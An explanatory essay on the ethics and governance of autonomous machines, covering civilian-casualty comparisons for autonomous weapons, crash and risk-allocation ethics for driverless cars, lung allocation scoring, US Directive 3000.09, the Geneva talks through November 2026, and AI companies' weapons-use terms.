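An example from Sparrow shows the drawbacks of each position. He compared a force that kills three civilians for every ten combatants with one that kills two. Suppose an army is justified in attacking 100 fighters in a town. Suppose also that independent testers have confirmed the robot's record, a named commander will be held responsible for it, and having it does not make the government more willing to go to war. The distant operator in the second row of the table and the figure of 23 are additions to his example.

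| Who decides on each attack | Expected civilian deaths |
|---|---|
| Soldiers in the town | 30 |
| A distant operator who sees what the robot's sensors detect | 23 |
| The robot alone | 20 |

Moor's approach favours the robot, since people have set its goals and the evidence of its competence is good. *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022) argues that any objection to these weapons has to outweigh the strong moral reasons for them. The law may also favour them. Attackers must take all feasible precautions to spare civilians. In a 2011 passage that Asaro himself quotes, Jakob Kellenberger, then president of the International Committee of the Red Cross, suggested that this duty might oblige a commander to consider remote-controlled weapons or robots if they would do less harm.

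If only the number of deaths matters, supporters must also prefer a robot to soldiers who would kill more civilians, even if the robot kills 29, including every child in a school that no soldier would have attacked. Most supporters would probably say that the kind of killing matters too, but then they can no longer dismiss their opponents for saying so.

Asaro and Heyns must reject the robot, but they don't have to choose the soldiers. Asaro wanted to invest in technology that helps people make better decisions, which in this case means helping the distant operator. Following their principle then leads to three more deaths than using the robot would, rather than ten. If the enemy jams the radio link, the operator can no longer take part and the difference is ten again. If the soldiers would kill 300 civilians and the robot 20, Heyns must still refuse to use the robot, because he held that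 nothing could outweigh the objection. Many people who share his principle would give it up somewhere between 30 and 300 deaths, which means they treat it as a weighty reason rather than an absolute ban.

Sparrow denied that an army could justify killing two civilians by pointing out that others kill three. He meant deliberate or negligent killing, for which he thought the right standard was perfection, because soldiers can choose not to do it. Both sides of the debate therefore need to know how the civilians died. Suppose soldiers kill 30 civilians and a robot kills 20. Of the 30, 25 were lawful side effects of attacks on fighters, and angry soldiers murdered the other five. Of the 20, 18 were side effects, and the robot mistook two for fighters. On Sparrow's view, the five murders are the soldiers' crimes, whereas the army brought about the two mistakes by sending a machine that it knew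 would make some. But an army also makes a choice when it sends soldiers knowing roughly how many people they will murder in anger.

The people in the town would presumably prefer the robot. Some have made this argument for American drones, saying that people in Pakistan's tribal areas preferred them to the Pakistani army. Sparrow called such consent coerced, because the army is in effect telling people to accept one danger or face a worse one. He is right that their preference cannot justify the attack. A mugger does not gain permission by asking whether his victim would rather face a knife or a gun. But if she says the knife and he brings out the gun, he has wronged her further. If the attack on the town is justified on other grounds, the townspeople's preference seems a good reason to choose the method they fear less.

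Purves, Jenkins and Strawser have to weigh the ten lives against the wrong of killing without moral reasons. They said the objection could be outweighed if the machines were significantly better than soldiers, but they did not say how many lives saved would be enough. The later reply by Jenkins and Purves suggests that those two would send the robot.

The battle could instead take place in an empty stretch of ocean, where a robot submarine can sink an enemy warship as reliably as a crewed one could, and no civilian is in danger either way. Protecting civilians would then be no reason to use the robot or to forbid it. Asaro and Heyns would still object, on behalf of the enemy sailors. Someone who objected strongly to the robot in the town but doesn't object here was probably worried about the civilians.

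## Do the arguments also hold for cars and medical machines?

Some of the case against autonomous weapons doesn't apply to driverless cars, because although they will kill people, nobody sends them out to do it. Sparrow's argument about contempt for the enemy doesn't apply because there is no enemy. Heyns's demand that a person make the decision to kill hardly applies when a car skids on ice and hits a pedestrian. Other arguments apply almost unchanged. Matthias described the responsibility gap using lifts and a Mars vehicle, not weapons, although *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) argues that autonomous machines need not create one. Arkin's standard, that a machine should do better than people but need not be perfect, suits cars better than weapons, because outsiders can check whether a car meets it.

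It takes a lot of driving to show that a driverless car is safer than human drivers. Goodall (2014), in *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes*, cited a calculation that a car must cover 725,000 miles without a crash before anyone can be 99 per cent confident that it crashes less often than human drivers. For fatal crashes, the figure is 300 million miles. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, passed 100 million miles in July 2025. That was more than enough to compare ordinary crashes, but only a third of Goodall's figure for fatal ones. American regulators also require such companies to report their crashes, while no army has to make a similar report after a drone strike.

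### Choosing how to crash

Noah Goodall, a transport researcher in Virginia, argued that even a car with perfect sensors would sometimes crash. For example, a distracted lorry driver could run into it from behind while it waits at a red light with other cars on every side. A human driver reacts in an instant, while an automated car follows instructions that somebody wrote months or years earlier, with time to think about who might get hurt.

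In his main example, a car is crossing a two-lane bridge when an oncoming bus veers into its lane. The car can drive off the bridge, hit the bus head-on, or try to squeeze past on the right, which works only if the bus swings back in time. Goodall suggested comparing the options with a simple formula:

f(X) = Σ s(x) × P(x | X)

X is a path the car could take, x is a possible outcome, s is its severity, and P is its probability if the car takes that path. Suppose driving off the bridge scores 8 for severity and the head-on crash scores 5. Squeezing past has a 10 per cent chance of avoiding a crash and a 90 per cent chance of one that scores 9, so its expected severity is 8.1. The head-on crash has the lowest score, so the car should hit the bus. If the bus had an even chance of swinging back, squeezing past would score 4.5 and become the best option.

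Goodall thought that estimating the probabilities was the hardest technical problem and that weighing the severities was the hardest moral one. If engineers measured severity in insurance costs, the car would hit the cheaper of two vehicles. If they measured it in injuries, it would hit a motorcyclist with a helmet to spare one without. He proposed starting with a few rules that most people accept, such as preferring injury to death and damage to injury, and having the car brake and evade whenever the rules gave no clear answer. Later, a neural network could learn from crashes that people had rated, within the limits of those rules, and eventually the car would explain its decisions in ordinary language. He was wary of using a network alone, because a manufacturer could hide in it a bias towards its own customers, and investigators might need years of crash statistics to find it.

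The philosopher Patrick Lin (2016) compared autonomous cars with weapons in *Why Ethics Matters for Autonomous Cars*, arguing that programming a car to prefer hitting one kind of object over another "very much resembles a targeting algorithm". If cars were programmed to hit whoever was better protected, Volvo owners would bear extra risk because they had bought a safe car, and some motorcyclists might stop wearing helmets. In another case, a car must hit either an eight-year-old girl or an 80-year-old grandmother, or it will kill both. Many people would spare the girl, but the code of ethics of the engineers' institute IEEE forbids discrimination by age. Lin was also uneasy about leaving the choice to chance when there may be reasons to prefer one outcome.

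The comparison with targeting is only partly right. A missile fails if its target vanishes, whereas the car would do its job better if the motorcyclist vanished just before the crash. Nobody wants the motorcyclist dead, and his death does not help to save anyone. But Lin's complaint about unfairness still applies, because a program that selects helmeted riders to hit penalizes people for being careful.

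### How much room to leave a cyclist

Most driving involves no such emergency, yet the programmer still has to divide up the risk. Suppose a car is passing between a cyclist on its right and a lorry on its left, with two metres of free space to share between them. Hitting the cyclist would do him 0.8 units of harm, on a scale where 1 is the worst possible, and would not hurt anyone in the car. Hitting the lorry would do 0.2 units of harm to each person in the car and none to the lorry driver. Risk is the chance of a collision multiplied by the harm. These invented figures are for a million passes:

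| Room for the cyclist | Room for the lorry | Collisions with the cyclist | Collisions with the lorry | Risk to the cyclist | Risk to each person in the car |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 m | 1.4 m | 20 | 4 | 16 | 0.8 |
| 1.0 m | 1.0 m | 10 | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| 1.4 m | 0.6 m | 4 | 20 | 3.2 | 4 |

A car built to avoid collisions of any kind would drive down the middle, while one built to protect its passengers would pass within 60 centimetres of the cyclist. A car built to minimise total risk would drive nearest the lorry with one person aboard, where the total is 7.2. With five people aboard, the total in that position rises to 23.2. The middle then has the lowest total, at 18, so the car would move there and leave the cyclist 40 centimetres less room. A rule that evened out the risk to each individual would keep the car near the lorry in both cases.

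Engineers have faced this choice in practice. A 2014 Google patent describes a car in the middle lane that moves away from a large truck on one side and closer to a small car on the other. Over millions of miles, that would shift some risk to drivers of small cars, who never agreed to it. In *Vehicle Automation and the Duty to Act*, Goodall (2014) asked whether a car should expose its own passengers to a small risk to protect others from an equal or larger one.

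*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) describes a planner that makes such trade-offs openly. It scores each path by its total risk, how unequally that risk is distributed, and the greatest harm anyone might suffer. Risks to people who created the danger count somewhat less. The planner also sets a maximum acceptable risk, which a path may exceed only if there is no alternative. That limit often matters most when the car could pass a cyclist, because it can usually stay behind and wait. German traffic law has a similar effect. Drivers in towns must leave at least 1.5 metres when passing a cyclist, which rules out all three positions in the table.

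The researchers ran their planner through 2,000 simulated scenarios and compared it with a "selfish" planner that considered only the car's own risk. The highest risks to cyclists and pedestrians were significantly lower with the new planner, while the highest risks to the car were similar. But few accidents happened in the simulation, and in those the two planners did about the same harm to other road users. The simulated traffic did not react to the car, so the team left out the rule about responsibility. They gave the other principles equal weights for the test and left society to choose the real weights, which people will argue about. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) adds that planners don't account for how risky a manoeuvre feels to others. A car may cut safely in front of a slower one and still frighten the people in the slower car.

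### Do trolley cases mislead?

In 2016 the philosophers Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids objected to treating car crashes as trolley problems. Nyholm (2023) restated their reasons in *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*. In a trolley case, everybody knows who will die on each track, while a car has only estimates. Philosophy teachers also tell students to ignore whether they would go to prison for pulling the switch, but nobody can ignore responsibility after a real crash. Google admitted partial responsibility when one of its test cars hit a bus in 2016, and Tesla denied any when a man died that year in a Tesla running on Autopilot. Finally, the people on the tracks are equally innocent, but on the road one person has often caused the danger by driving recklessly, and it may be fair for that person to bear more of the risk.

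Geoff Keeling, another philosopher, replied that trolley cases are idealisations, like the ideal gas law in physics, and help people work out their priorities even if no car ever meets one. The helmet example supports him, because it exposes a fault in the rule "do the least harm" that would matter even if no car ever had to choose between two motorcyclists. Still, Nyholm and Smids were right that most of the programming deals with uncertain outcomes. The choice is then about who faces more danger, rather than who dies, and with enough cars on the road, a small difference in danger adds up to deaths.

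The Stanford engineer Chris Gerdes would use the law to settle many of these conflicts. As Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* explains, the car must not violate the duty of care it owes to other people. If a cyclist breaks the traffic rules and rides into its path, the car must not swerve into a driver who is obeying them. Lawlor (2022), in *The Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, also argued that cars should not swerve in such dilemmas, and that even people who would divert the trolley should accept this.

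Streetsblog USA's *The False Trolley Problem at the Heart of the Autonomous Vehicle Debate* (2025) used the "Idaho stop", in which a cyclist treats a stop sign as a give-way sign, to argue against this view. Some American states allow it and others do not, so the same cyclist might lose his protection by crossing a state line. This is a good objection to using traffic law to measure how much someone's life should count, but a weaker one to the rule against swerving, which protects the other driver whatever the cyclist deserves. The car should still brake as hard as it can for the cyclist. Geisslinger and his co-authors similarly reduced the weight of a rule-breaker's risk but never let it fall to zero.

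### What people say they would accept

A car that does not swerve may be hard to defend in public. *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?* (Malle, Scheutz and colleagues, 2015) reports two online experiments in which 316 participants judged either a person or a robot that could sacrifice one life to save several. Participants expected the sacrifice more from the robot than from the person, and blamed the robot more if it did not make it. They generally thought the person was permitted to make the sacrifice, but blamed him more for making it than for doing nothing. *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?* (Malle and Scheutz) found more evidence of this difference in three studies where one death would save four people. *Blaming the Reluctant Robot* (Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz, 2021) found that both Americans and Japanese put more blame on robots that failed to intervene.

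People may still not want machines to make such decisions. *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions*, a 2018 paper by the psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray, reported nine studies that found this aversion in driving, law, medicine and war, even when the machine's decision turned out well. Participants tended to think that machines could neither fully think nor feel, which partly explained their aversion. Limiting the machine to giving advice showed some promise for making it more acceptable. These results are compatible with the earlier ones, because someone may prefer that a robot not be in charge but still expect it to save the larger number if it is.

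The largest survey was the Moral Machine, a website built by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Visitors saw cartoons of a driverless car about to crash and chose which of two groups it should kill. By 2018 the researchers had collected about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Visitors most strongly preferred sparing humans over animals, more people over fewer, and the young over the old, though the preference for the young varied considerably between countries. The visitors were volunteers, disproportionately young men, and they had to pick one group. In 2020 Bigman and Gray reported that most people wanted cars to treat everyone in such dilemmas equally when given that option.

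Krügel and Uhl (2022), in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, asked about risk instead of certain death. Participants in Germany slid a driverless car sideways between two other vehicles, choosing among 99 positions. The middle position made a crash least likely, and any crash would kill everyone involved. On average they moved the car away from the vehicle with more people in it, even when they imagined themselves as its passenger. The shift was small, about two positions for each increase of one in the ratio of passengers. They also gave a cyclist slightly more room than a car with one passenger. The sample was meant to represent the German population, but the results include only the 1,807 of 4,104 starters who passed two comprehension questions. Participants also only imagined the risk, which is easier than taking it.

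The Moral Machine team argued that a perfect ethical program would be useless if people refused to ride in cars that used it. That is a good reason to ask people what they think, but it doesn't justify doing whatever most of them prefer. Visitors to the Moral Machine website tended to spare people of higher social status, yet few would accept a car running over a homeless man to save an executive, however many visitors preferred it. Surveys can show that a rule needs a better public explanation, or that the people who wrote it overlooked something, but somebody still has to argue for the rule.

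### The German rules and who pays

A German government commission of lawyers, philosophers, engineers and others published 20 rules for automated driving in 2017. As Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, in *The Trolley, the Bull Bar, and Why Engineers Should Care*, point out, the code starts with safety: a licence is not justifiable unless the system promises at least to reduce harm. For accidents that no precaution can prevent, the commission said the following:

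- Human life takes priority over animals and property.
- A car may not distinguish between people by age, sex, or physical or mental condition.
- Nobody may offset one victim against another, although a general program to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable.
- People who take part in creating the risk must not sacrifice people who do not.
- Engineers cannot standardise a true choice between one life and another, or program it in a way that is ethically beyond question.

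These rules forbid Lin's car from using the girl's age, eight, as a reason to spare her. They are less clear about the full car beside the cyclist, where reducing the expected number of injuries means moving closer to him. The commission accepted the general aim of reducing injuries but did not want a program to weigh identified people against one another, and a planner that counts passengers before each manoeuvre comes close to doing that.

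When somebody dies, the law usually makes a person or company pay, but the rules differ from place to place. In Germany, the vehicle's keeper is liable even if they did nothing wrong. In Britain, under a 2018 act, the insurer pays the victims of an automated car that was driving itself and can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. A 2024 act, which the government aims to bring fully into force in 2027, will make an authorised company responsible for how the car drives, rather than the person in the seat. A new European directive treats software as a product, so victims can claim for defects in it without proving carelessness, but it covers only products that go on sale after 9 December 2026.

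In the United States, victims' families mostly rely on state law and the courts. The safety operator of the Uber car that killed a pedestrian in 2018 pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Prosecutors had already decided not to charge Uber. In 2019 a Tesla on Autopilot killed a young woman while its driver was reaching for his phone. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned two-thirds of the responsibility to the driver and one-third to Tesla, and ordered the company to pay about $243 million, including punitive damages. Autopilot requires an attentive driver, so the verdict is a weak guide to cases involving a taxi that has no driver to share the blame.

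Assigning liability is easier for cars than for weapons because the victim and the owner usually answer to the same courts, and owners must carry insurance. The family of a villager killed by a foreign army's drone has neither advantage. Car insurers also accept responsibility in advance, much as Champagne and Tonkens wanted a general to do, but they agree only to pay damages, not to go to prison.

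### Who gets the lung?

Much medical software still does what MYCIN and MedEthEx did, which is to advise someone who then decides. The allocation of donated organs is a harder case, and Goodall mentioned it as a possible model for cars because it already puts numbers on a moral choice. Since March 2023 the United States has ranked patients waiting for a lung by a score out of 100:

| What the score measures | Most points |
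|---|---|
| How soon the patient is likely to die without a transplant | 25 |
| How long the patient is likely to live with one | 25 |
| Blood type, height or immune sensitivity that makes a match hard to find | 15 |
| Access for children (20) and for people who once donated an organ (5) | 25 |
| The distance and difficulty of getting the lung to the patient | 10 |

This score is a weighted sum, like the ones Gips described in 1991. It takes age into account, which the German commission forbade cars to do, and the 20 points for children can put a child ahead of an adult who is likely to die sooner. Anyone who thinks age must never matter when lives conflict must also object to the score. But there are reasons to treat the cases differently. Everyone on the list has asked for a lung, the points are public, and doctors have time to check the facts about each patient, whereas a car has a fraction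 of a second to guess the age of a pedestrian who has joined no list. People can also correct the score. Within months of its introduction, monitoring showed that patients with blood type O were getting too few transplants, and the organ network changed the weights.

A computer uses the score to rank patients, but a transplant surgeon makes the final decision to accept or decline the lung for her patient. She cannot give it to another patient whom she thinks more deserving, so her approval protects her patient from an unsuitable lung but does not decide who comes first. A committee decided that when it chose the score's weights, after asking patients, professionals and the public which goals mattered most. Asaro would want a human to judge each case. That demand is at least plausible for killing in war, but here it could make matters worse, because a surgeon free to choose between patients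 might favour the ones she knows. A doctor who believes the score understates how ill her patient is can ask a review board of other specialists to raise it.

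## Which rules have governments and professional bodies adopted?

Official rules for robots mostly assign duties to designers, owners and commanders, and none to the machine. The lung score works similarly, since a computer applies it but the committee that wrote it has to defend it. No government seems to have adopted Asimov's laws or to require armed robots to carry anything like Arkin's ethical governor. The early writers who insisted that people stay responsible had far more influence on the rules than those who wanted to build moral machines.

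### Rules for the people behind the robot

In 2009 the American roboticist Robin Murphy and David Woods, who studies how people work with automation, proposed replacements for Asimov's laws. They thought the biggest problem with the First Law was that it made the robot responsible for safety. In law a robot is a product, so after an accident people look for whoever set it up badly or failed to stop it. In paraphrase, their three laws are:

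1. Nobody may deploy a robot unless the robot and the people working with it meet the highest legal and professional standards of safety and ethics.
2. A robot must respond to people in ways that suit their roles.
3. A robot must have enough autonomy to protect itself, as long as it can hand over control smoothly and this does not conflict with the first two laws.

The second law replaces obedience with a response that depends on who gives the order. A robot might ignore a hacker, for example, or ask a superior to confirm an order that exceeds someone's authority. The third law reflects research on automation, which had found that clumsy handovers between machines and people contribute to accidents.

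Murphy and Woods also rejected the excuse that nobody could have predicted a particular failure. A designer may not know when a robot will lose its radio signal, but knows that it sometimes will, so the robot should have a safe response and carry a recorder for investigators. This answers part of Matthias's argument about the responsibility gap. Murphy and Woods's laws don't forbid armed robots, though an army would have to show that its robots and operators met the standards.

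A group of experts convened by two British research councils went further in September 2010 with five principles of robotics, though these had no legal force. The group included Alan Winfield, who later built the robot that kept another robot out of a hole. The second principle is that humans, not robots, are responsible agents, and the fifth is that people should be able to find out who is legally responsible for any robot. Deborah Johnson had argued for much the same division between people and machines. The first principle is that nobody should design robots solely or primarily to kill or harm people, except in the interests of national security. That exception covers almost any armed robot a government would buy, so the principle mostly restricts armed robots built for private buyers.

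Professional bodies later turned some of these ideas into voluntary technical standards. In 2021 the engineers' institute IEEE published a standard on transparency, drafted by a working group that Winfield chaired. It sets out graded levels of transparency, one of which requires that a user can ask a robot why it has just done something and get an immediate answer. A care robot could meet that level without doing any moral reasoning.

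### Two answers in the same week

The campaign against autonomous weapons began in 2009 with the International Committee for Robot Arms Control. Its founders opposed machines that decide to kill. They also wanted limits on the range and weapons of remote-controlled systems, and a ban on arming uncrewed systems with nuclear weapons. They were a handful of academics whom governments could easily ignore.

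On 19 November 2012, Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic published *Losing Humanity*. It called for a treaty to ban fully autonomous weapons before anyone had built them. It drew on several of the early objections: such weapons could not reliably recognise civilians, they would lack compassion, and nobody could fairly be held responsible for what they did. A coalition called the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots launched publicly the following spring.

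The US Defense Department issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, two days after *Losing Humanity* appeared. The Federation of American Scientists reported at the time that the directive aimed to reduce failures that could lead to "unintended engagements", including failures caused by coding errors, enemy hacking and lost communications. The directive treated these weapons as a risk to manage, much as Lin, Bekey and Abney had recommended in 2008.

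### What "appropriate levels of human judgment" requires

The central rule of the directive, which the department kept in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), is that the design of these weapons must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In practice this involves several things:

- Engineers must test the weapon under realistic conditions, including against an enemy who is trying to defeat it.
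- Senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons twice, before development and again before use in the field. The deputy secretary of defense can waive this review if there is an urgent military need.
- One exemption from the review covers weapons that defend a base or vehicle against sudden attacks, under an operator's supervision, by striking objects rather than people. This is close to Canning's rule that machines should target machines.
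- People who authorise or operate the weapon must follow the law of war and the rules of engagement, a duty that Garamone (2023), in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, reported the revision had kept.

The directive does not require a human in the loop. An article in War on the Rocks, a defence publication, pointed out that the directive prohibits no type of autonomous weapon, and argued that the important judgement is the one people make before they deploy the weapon. The US government had told other countries in 2018 that "appropriate" is a flexible word, and that the right level of human judgement depends on the weapon and the circumstances. The directive therefore leaves officials free to treat an hour-long attack as one decision. An officer could send an autonomous weapon against tanks in one valley for an hour and comply without seeing any of the targets.

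This flexibility has a practical justification, since a gun that shoots down missiles needs less supervision than a drone over a town. But it also makes it hard for people outside the department to tell when a commander has exercised too little judgement. Two officials could both read the directive correctly and still disagree about whether a weapon complies.

The 2023 revision changed little of this. The text grew from 15 pages to 24, with a flowchart for officials and a working group to coordinate reviews, but according to Breaking Defense it imposed no major new limits. The next update may change more. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* explains that a presidential memorandum on 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days, and annual reviews after that, to keep pace with AI. The update was still pending in late July, when Just Security argued for tighter definitions, and it is unclear whether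 the department met the 3 September deadline.

Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) worried that a hurried revision might weaken testing or human judgement, and asked the defense secretary in a letter what would limit those risks. The Senate Armed Services Committee put the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" into its draft defence bill for 2027, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. If that became law, a defense secretary could no longer drop the requirement by rewriting the directive, but could still decide what counts as appropriate.

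Targeting doctrine that the Pentagon revised in April 2026 may indicate where policy is heading. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, describes the doctrine's plans for systems in which AI starts an action and people monitor it. The doctrine also suggests that the speed of future wars may require "completely autonomous systems", a prediction Sparrow made in 2007. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions", a stronger promise than the directive makes.

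### The talks in Geneva

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations in Geneva since 2014, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The 1980 treaty now has 128 parties and includes separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Diplomats first held informal meetings of experts. The parties then set up a formal Group of Governmental Experts in 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*.

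In 2019 the parties endorsed 11 general guiding principles from the group's early work. One is that people must keep responsibility for decisions to use weapons because nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. Sparrow would agree that a machine cannot be held accountable, but he disputed the principle's assumption that some person can always fairly be held accountable.

The convention's parties decide by consensus, so a single country can stop a proposal. In December 2021 most parties wanted to start negotiating new rules but failed to get agreement. Human Rights Watch mainly blamed Russia, the United States, India and Israel, and counted 40 countries that had called for new law. China was one of the 40, but it called only for a ban on using the weapons, which would leave it free to develop them.

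Supporters of a treaty then turned to the UN General Assembly, where no country has a veto. The Assembly passed its first resolution on the subject in December 2023 by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions, and a second a year later by 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions. Neither resolution is legally binding, and the second did not order treaty negotiations. Human Rights Watch attributed this to strong opposition from a few states, notably the United States.

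The Assembly also addressed Wiener's old fear of push-button war. In 2025 it voted 118 to 9 to demand human control over the command systems of nuclear weapons. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists most of the officially recognised nuclear powers (France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) among the nine that voted against.

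### The experts' text of September 2026

On 4 September 2026, after three years of work on one draft, the expert group adopted a report by consensus. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, described the contents at a meeting the following week, in a session that appears in an automatic transcript, United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The report contains "elements of an instrument", meaning material that could go into a future agreement:

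- a description of what a lethal autonomous weapon is;
- a statement that the existing law of war applies to these weapons, with related prohibitions;
- a requirement for human judgement and control, as a way of complying with the law;
- measures to reduce risk at each stage of a weapon's life, based on people being able to understand its likely effects;
- measures on responsibility and accountability.

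Countries had disagreed for years about how to describe lethal autonomous weapons systems. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from the previous December, describes such a system as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention.

The risk measures resemble Filler and others' view of the responsibility gap, that people must not use a weapon whose effects they cannot anticipate. The third element uses the language of human control but does not adopt the philosophers' full account of it. An Italian delegate said that people could exercise this control "directly or indirectly", which seems to allow for the case of the officer with the valley.

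Several delegates regretted omissions from the text. Austria's delegate said that a few delegations had fundamentally changed it at the last minute and removed important paragraphs. Panama's delegate complained that it no longer included ethical considerations or guidance on how to apply human judgement in practice. These omissions leave little room for the dignity argument, which Heyns had thought could outweigh every practical advantage. RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень* cites a September report that the United States and Russia had removed a requirement that a person check AI-chosen targets before a strike.

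Another gap concerns weapons that change after their makers finish them. France's delegate said more work was needed on the legal review of modified systems and on limits to a system's ability to alter its own mission parameters. The American delegate also wanted more discussion of when to review modifications. Matthias's argument and the drone that learned to bomb ambulances raise the same questions. The experts could agree that the law applies to such a drone, but not on who must check it again after it learns something new.

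The International Committee of the Red Cross recommended that the experts add two stricter rules, which would ban autonomous weapons that target people and restrict the others to objects that are military by nature (ICRC 2026). The second rule would allow attacks on tanks but not on bridges, which become military targets only because of how an army uses them. The proposal is close to Canning's old idea. It does not fully satisfy critics who object to machines killing anyone, because tanks have crews.

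### Who wanted a treaty

At the September meeting, delegates also explained what they wanted to happen next.

| Country | What its delegate wanted | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Austria | Negotiations on a protocol | More discussion would not settle the open issues, and the technology is moving quickly |
| Switzerland | Negotiations towards a binding instrument, possibly with some non-binding parts | More talks alone would not match the urgency or the progress made |
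| France | A new mandate, possibly to negotiate | Views differ, so it would work towards a mandate everyone could accept |
| India | More time for discussion | Rules should not impede legitimate research or stigmatise the technology |
| United States | A multi-year mandate with more meetings | The legal and technical questions need more detailed work |
| Russia | A group that stays a forum for discussion | Existing law fully applies, and the weapons can reduce harm |

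Russia's second reason resembles Arkin's claim that autonomous weapons could make war less harmful. But Arkin wanted the machine to obey rules that people could inspect, while Russia's delegate thought each state should decide what form human control takes. Under Russia's approach, an outsider would have no common standard for judging whether a particular army's weapons spared civilians, even if they could.

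In October 2026 the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved a resolution calling for negotiation of an instrument. Anews reported that 163 states backed the call. Diplomats use the word "instrument" for both binding and non-binding agreements, so these states had not necessarily agreed to a binding treaty.

The convention's Review Conference, which meets every five years, opened in Geneva on 16 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations. Human Rights Watch (2026), Amnesty International and the campaign, now called Stop Killer Robots, asked governments to finish a protocol within a year. The campaign counted more than 95 countries that supported a treaty during the conference, A News reported.

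Early on 21 November, after negotiating all night, the parties gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate" an instrument by consensus, but no mandate to negotiate one. In 2028 the group is to recommend the instrument's legal form, including whether it should be a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said the possibility of a binding agreement was "still open". But the experts also have to agree by consensus, so the states that blocked a negotiating mandate this year can still block a binding protocol in 2028.

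Press accounts differ on who was responsible:

- The Associated Press, in the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026), reported that activists accused Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language, and that advocacy groups mostly blamed Russia for obstruction.
- Reuters, as relayed by Khaama Press, reported that around 100 countries wanted binding rules soon and that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach.
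- The Guardian, as relayed by Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, reported that Russia led the opposition and that American diplomats looked for a compromise but hesitated to accept a binding treaty. It added that Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey preferred a non-binding agreement, while China and Iran supported a new protocol or were open to one.

These accounts are more compatible than they first appear, because a country can oppose a binding treaty without obstructing a conference. Russia seems to have done both. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reported that Russia's procedural objections forced several formal meetings to be cancelled. The United States opposed an early commitment to binding rules but accepted the compromise. France's position is less clear, since its delegate had said in September that the next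 mandate could be for negotiations. It may have been willing to negotiate while preferring a non-binding result.

Supporters could still write a treaty elsewhere, as other governments did with landmines and cluster munitions. It could be stricter, because no opponent would have a veto, but it would bind only the countries that joined. If Russia, the United States and Israel stayed out, many of the armies most likely to use autonomous weapons would have no new obligations. The early argument that each country fears falling behind its rivals would also still apply to them.

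### What AI companies allow

Companies that sell AI now set some limits on autonomous weapons through their terms of use and contracts. These limits vary and can change quickly. Google promised in 2018 not to build AI for weapons, but dropped the promise in February 2025. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's general usage policies prohibits using its services to develop or use weapons, but a government can negotiate its own terms.

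A dispute over such terms became public in February 2026. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that these weapons might prove critical for national defence, but that current AI was not reliable enough to run them. His objection was therefore closer to Sharkey's doubts about recognising civilians than to Asaro's principle, and more reliable models could resolve it.

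Pentagon officials said they did not want to use AI in weapons without human involvement, but would not let a supplier set the limits. The government ordered agencies to stop using Claude and labelled Anthropic a risk to the military supply chain. Anthropic sued. In March, a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, and in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related measure.

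OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon during the dispute. It said nobody could use its models to direct autonomous weapons, but the contract language it published forbids this only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. The company added that the contract refers to those policies as they stood at signing, so a later change would not loosen it. The policy in force then was the 2023 directive, which requires appropriate levels of human judgement but does not require a person to approve each strike.
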